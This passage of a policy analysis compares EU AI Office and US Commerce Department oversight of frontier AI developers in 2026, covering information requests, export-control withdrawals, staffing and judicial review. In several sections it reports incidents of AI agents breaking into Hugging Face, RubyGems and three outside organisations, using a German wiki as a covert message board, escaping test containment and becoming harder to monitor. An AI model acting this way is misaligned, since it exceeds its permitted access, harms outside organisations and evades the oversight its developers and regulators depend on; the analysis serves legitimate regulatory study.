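Legal backing has probably had its clearest effect on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But these companies had already promised in Seoul to publish such policies, and concern about customers, investors or the institute's own grades could also have led them to produce the same documents.

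OpenAI's position on California's SB 53 shows how hard the motives are to separate. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) cited its plan to sign the EU code when it urged California not to duplicate rules companies already faced elsewhere. It also lobbied against SB 53. A year later, after the break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought that OpenAI might partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also hold back its competitors and help it look responsible to regulators and investors.

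There is much less evidence that the laws have changed decisions about releasing models. Google, OpenAI and xAI each released the disputed model and argued that their promises allowed it. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge after SB 53 had taken effect. No company seems to have said publicly that it held back a model because SB 53 or the EU code required it to. This record is biased towards failures, however, because watchdogs look for broken promises, and nobody outside a company would know if its lawyers had quietly persuaded engineers to spend another month on testing.

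The penalties also differ too much to support a single conclusion about legal backing. Gallagher compares SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. Bad publicity may well deter OpenAI more than the fine would. The EU's fines can be much larger, but the Commission has been able to impose them only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge their effect.

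Meta is the most useful comparison because it refused to sign the EU code but has the same duties under the Act as the companies that signed. Its rise from sixth to fourth place in the safety index suggests that a company can improve without signing, but doesn't show whether the statute, its reputation or pressure from rivals was responsible. The AI Office could find out more by comparing Meta's internal testing and release decisions with those of signatories, before and after August 2026. Unlike the public, it has the legal power to request the records.

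## Have regulators used their discretion well?

The AI Office can now demand companies' internal records under a statute written for AI. The US government has no such statute for frontier models, so it has relied on export controls and on asking companies to cooperate. In 2026 the AI Office and the US government both faced models whose behaviour or hacking ability alarmed them.

### The Commission before it had powers

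According to EUbusiness, the Commission promised to work closely with providers, particularly those that signed the code, during the year from August 2025 before its enforcement powers began. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the AI Office would respond to dangers that arose during that year by acting on "qualified alerts" from the scientific panel. But the Commission did not announce the panel's appointment until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so for ten of the twelve months the panel had no members to issue alerts.

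In spring 2026, EU institutions wanted to examine Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking, but they did not yet have formal powers to do so. OpenAI approached the Commission on its own initiative, but Anthropic was harder to deal with, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* adds that Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August.

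Anthropic had offered ENISA access by June, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. By 10 September the agency was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. This is consistent with Ayres and Braithwaite's account of how a regulator gets cooperation by mentioning a power it has not used, although Anthropic may have had other reasons for offering access.

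### The first formal requests

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal letters, titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler thought the requests were less simple than the title suggests. According to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a letter.

Most of these letters seem to have been about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the letters went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

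Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety and security. The Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither a person nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

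Virkkunen said some providers got no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. As of mid-September, the Commission had not disclosed whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. A company that ignores a first request gets a second, and can then be fined for not answering.

Informal dialogue is a sensible way to use a small staff, since a formal demand adds little if a company will hand over the same documents when asked. But it leaves little public record, so outsiders may learn least about the companies that talk to the Commission most. These probably include the companies with the most capable models.

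### Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested the cooperative approach. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, a rapporteur for the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). On 31 July, two days before those powers took effect, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

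Benifei's complaint may be a little unfair. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, although it is unclear whether it did so before publishing the blog post. The Commission also could not have compelled an earlier answer. But later events supported the wider point that the EU depends on companies and outside researchers to find out what has happened.

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki in Graz, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 prohibits undue delay in reporting, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. On 11 September researchers published details of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes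 software packages.

OpenAI reported the wiki incident even though the duty to report may not have covered it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so none of the usual deadlines clearly applied.

Regnier gave the Commission's bluntest answer to its critics on 11 September, telling providers to "get their house in order" and calling the Act "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". Regnier added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

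The AI Office made formal demands of the two companies within about a month. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), relying on Euronews, reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged these insufficient and sent requests for information. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported the demand on 9 October. The scientific panel held a special meeting the same day on models that had escaped control.

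Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Commission can probably question both companies without winning that argument, because they also sell systemic-risk models in the EU, and how they contain and monitor models in tests bears on how safely they run the models they sell. It might have to win the argument before fining either company over the escape itself.

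*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had decided for itself how much loss of monitoring to accept in GPT-6 Astra, so the Commission was questioning one of the judgements that the code leaves largely to companies.

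*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was assessing the replies on 6 December. Bloomberg expected that the Commission might open formal proceedings as early as that month. Until then, the Commission seems to have used only the mildest of its formal powers. It has not announced an evaluation of a model under Article 92, a request for corrective measures or a fine. ENISA's tests do not appear to be an Article 92 evaluation.

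### Should the Commission have moved faster?

An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, calls on the Commission to follow up its requests with every further step if necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain organised the letter, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament joined them. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare, such as training compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own statements.

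The second demand is the stronger one. Four months is a short time for a new regulator to gather evidence, and a fine would help nobody if a court later annulled it for poor preparation. But if the Commission asks more questions, it will again get answers written by the companies. It can evaluate a model without waiting for those answers if it is investigating a systemic risk, and two incidents in which models broke into other organisations' systems look like a good reason to do so.

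The AI Office may not have enough staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people in late July. In June, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, so the figures of 36 and 40 may count different posts. If about 70 models exceed 10^25 FLOP, a staff of 36 would mean about one person for every two models.

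According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement it would have to do. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

Outside experts can fill some of the gap. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, including Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Marius Hobbhahn, all three of whom helped write work described in earlier sections. The panel's members advise on how to classify and evaluate models. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, who specializes in the safety and control of AI systems, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

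Under its implementing regulation of July 2026, the European Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model without a separate call for applicants. But it must first consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is reasonable, but it may exclude some of the people who know the models best, because outside evaluators often work under contract to developers.

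The procedural regulation for general-purpose models is already in force, so the rules of procedure are not what is holding the Commission back. A second regulation, still in draft, covers AI *systems*, the products built on models. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supports the draft's safeguards for companies and recommends better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

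### The American interventions

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare.

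A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It belonged to the same class as Mythos Preview, which the company had restricted to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Governments normally use such controls to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign rivals. The models came back on 1 July. In Europe, Cornelißen cites the decision as a warning to software developers that a model they depend on can suddenly become unavailable.

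OpenAI, for its part, initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to.

Lawfare concludes that the administration has in practice created a licensing system. The order makes early access voluntary. But a company that has seen a rival lose its two best models three days after a launch has a strong reason to offer access and wait until officials seem satisfied, much as it would if the law required approval.

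In some respects, a company is worse off under the present arrangement than it would be under a licensing law such as Senator Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act. Under a licensing law, it would at least know that it needed approval and who could give it. Now it cannot look up what would satisfy the government, or whether what was enough in May would still be enough in June.

However, two known episodes are weak evidence of a system. The government might have intervened because these particular models worried it, and might leave most others alone. Without published criteria, companies cannot tell whether such a system exists, and cautious ones will probably assume that they need approval.

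### The case for acting quickly

The government has a good argument for acting quickly. Only two months earlier, Anthropic itself had treated a model of this class as too dangerous for general release. If officials believed that the new safeguards were too weak, consulting first would have given attackers more time with the model. No federal law let them block its release directly, and California's SB 53 does not provide for that either, so they used a power they already had. The withdrawal was also temporary.

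It is less clear how dangerous the models were. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Officials may have had evidence that Epoch did not.

An emergency can justify regulators acting before they publish criteria, but it hardly explains keeping the criteria secret for months. Advocacy groups asked for the framework in September, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration could withhold test details that would help an attacker and still publish which models it wants to see, how long a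 review takes and who decides.

### Criteria, reasons and hearings

Suppose Alder plans to launch a much larger model in both markets next spring. For the EU, it can use published texts to work out the dates for notifying the Commission, finishing its safety framework and delivering its model report. But it will not know how secure a test environment has to be, or what would make the Commission move from questions to an evaluation. For the United States, it can read the state laws and the White House accord, but it would not learn from either what might lead the Commerce Department to intervene.

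The Commission has to give reasons for its formal steps, from requests for information to fines, but it gives them mainly to the company concerned. The public has had to rely on speeches, spokespeople and leaks, and Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the August requests. The Commerce Department may have explained its decision to Anthropic in detail, but without published criteria, that explanation is of little use to the next developer.

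The *right to be heard* is also stronger in the EU, at least before a fine. Once the Commission has sent preliminary findings to a company, the company can ask to see the file. It gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with other firms' secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file under a duty of confidentiality. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has this right yet, because it doesn't apply before that stage. Under the regulation, a company also gets no such hearing before urgent interim measures, so it could lose access to the European market with little warning too.

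American export rules ordinarily let a company appeal within the Commerce Department after a decision goes against it. In June, only three days passed between launch and withdrawal. That left little time for a hearing before the decision, although Anthropic and the government may have been talking before the launch.

### Courts and equal treatment

A company that the Commission fines can challenge the fine in the EU courts. A case before the Court of Justice suspends the Commission's five-year time limit, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. American courts have much less room to review export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which the Commerce Department's controls mainly rest, exempts decisions under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. A company could still claim that a decision was unconstitutional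 or went beyond the Act, but it could not challenge the decision just for being arbitrary.

Courts also have little to review when a company does what officials ask. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so the decision was formally OpenAI's. The Commission's informal dialogues have the same weakness, although participating companies know which formal powers the Commission could use next.

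Even full judicial review can come too late. The EU courts were still considering ByteDance's challenge three years after the Commission designated the company, whereas Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. For a withdrawal that short, an emergency hearing within days would protect a company better than a judgment years later.

*Consistency* is the hardest quality to judge from outside. The US government used a compulsory power against Anthropic but only made a request of OpenAI. GPT-5.6 may have been less worrying, or OpenAI may have agreed to something that Anthropic refused. Officials could also have treated the two companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, and nothing they have published rules that out.

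The Commission has also not always explained why it treats companies differently. It had a clear and relevant reason for choosing which companies to ask about copyright. But Borak mentions a hacking incident involving one of Meta's models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports of the November questions name only OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's case may have been less serious, or the Commission may have dealt with it in other ways, but it has given no public explanation.

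### Discretion with and without a statute for AI

Both authorities act under some law, but the EU legislature wrote its statute for AI models and decided in advance which duties the Commission could enforce, how, and up to what fine. Congress gave the Commerce Department its powers mainly to control what reaches foreign countries, so a developer can learn little from the law about when a model is safe enough to release. The EU's approach has made the Commission more predictable and left a better record for courts to examine. So far, though, the Commission has not been quick, and it has not shown that its requests have made any model safer.

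The United States acted quickly, but a regulator may not need such loose powers to act in an emergency. The Commission can already order interim measures, and a statute could give an American agency a similar power with a time limit and a duty to publish its reasons afterwards. The Commission would still have to show that it can use its power within days, which it has not yet had to do.

The two records are also hard to compare because the authorities faced different problems. The Commission was mostly investigating past incidents, whereas the Commerce Department was trying to prevent harm from newly released models. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, and the American record consists of one known withdrawal and one limited release. Outsiders might never learn whether the withdrawal stopped a serious cyberattack, and any dangerous model the Commission has left on the market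 may not have caused damage yet.
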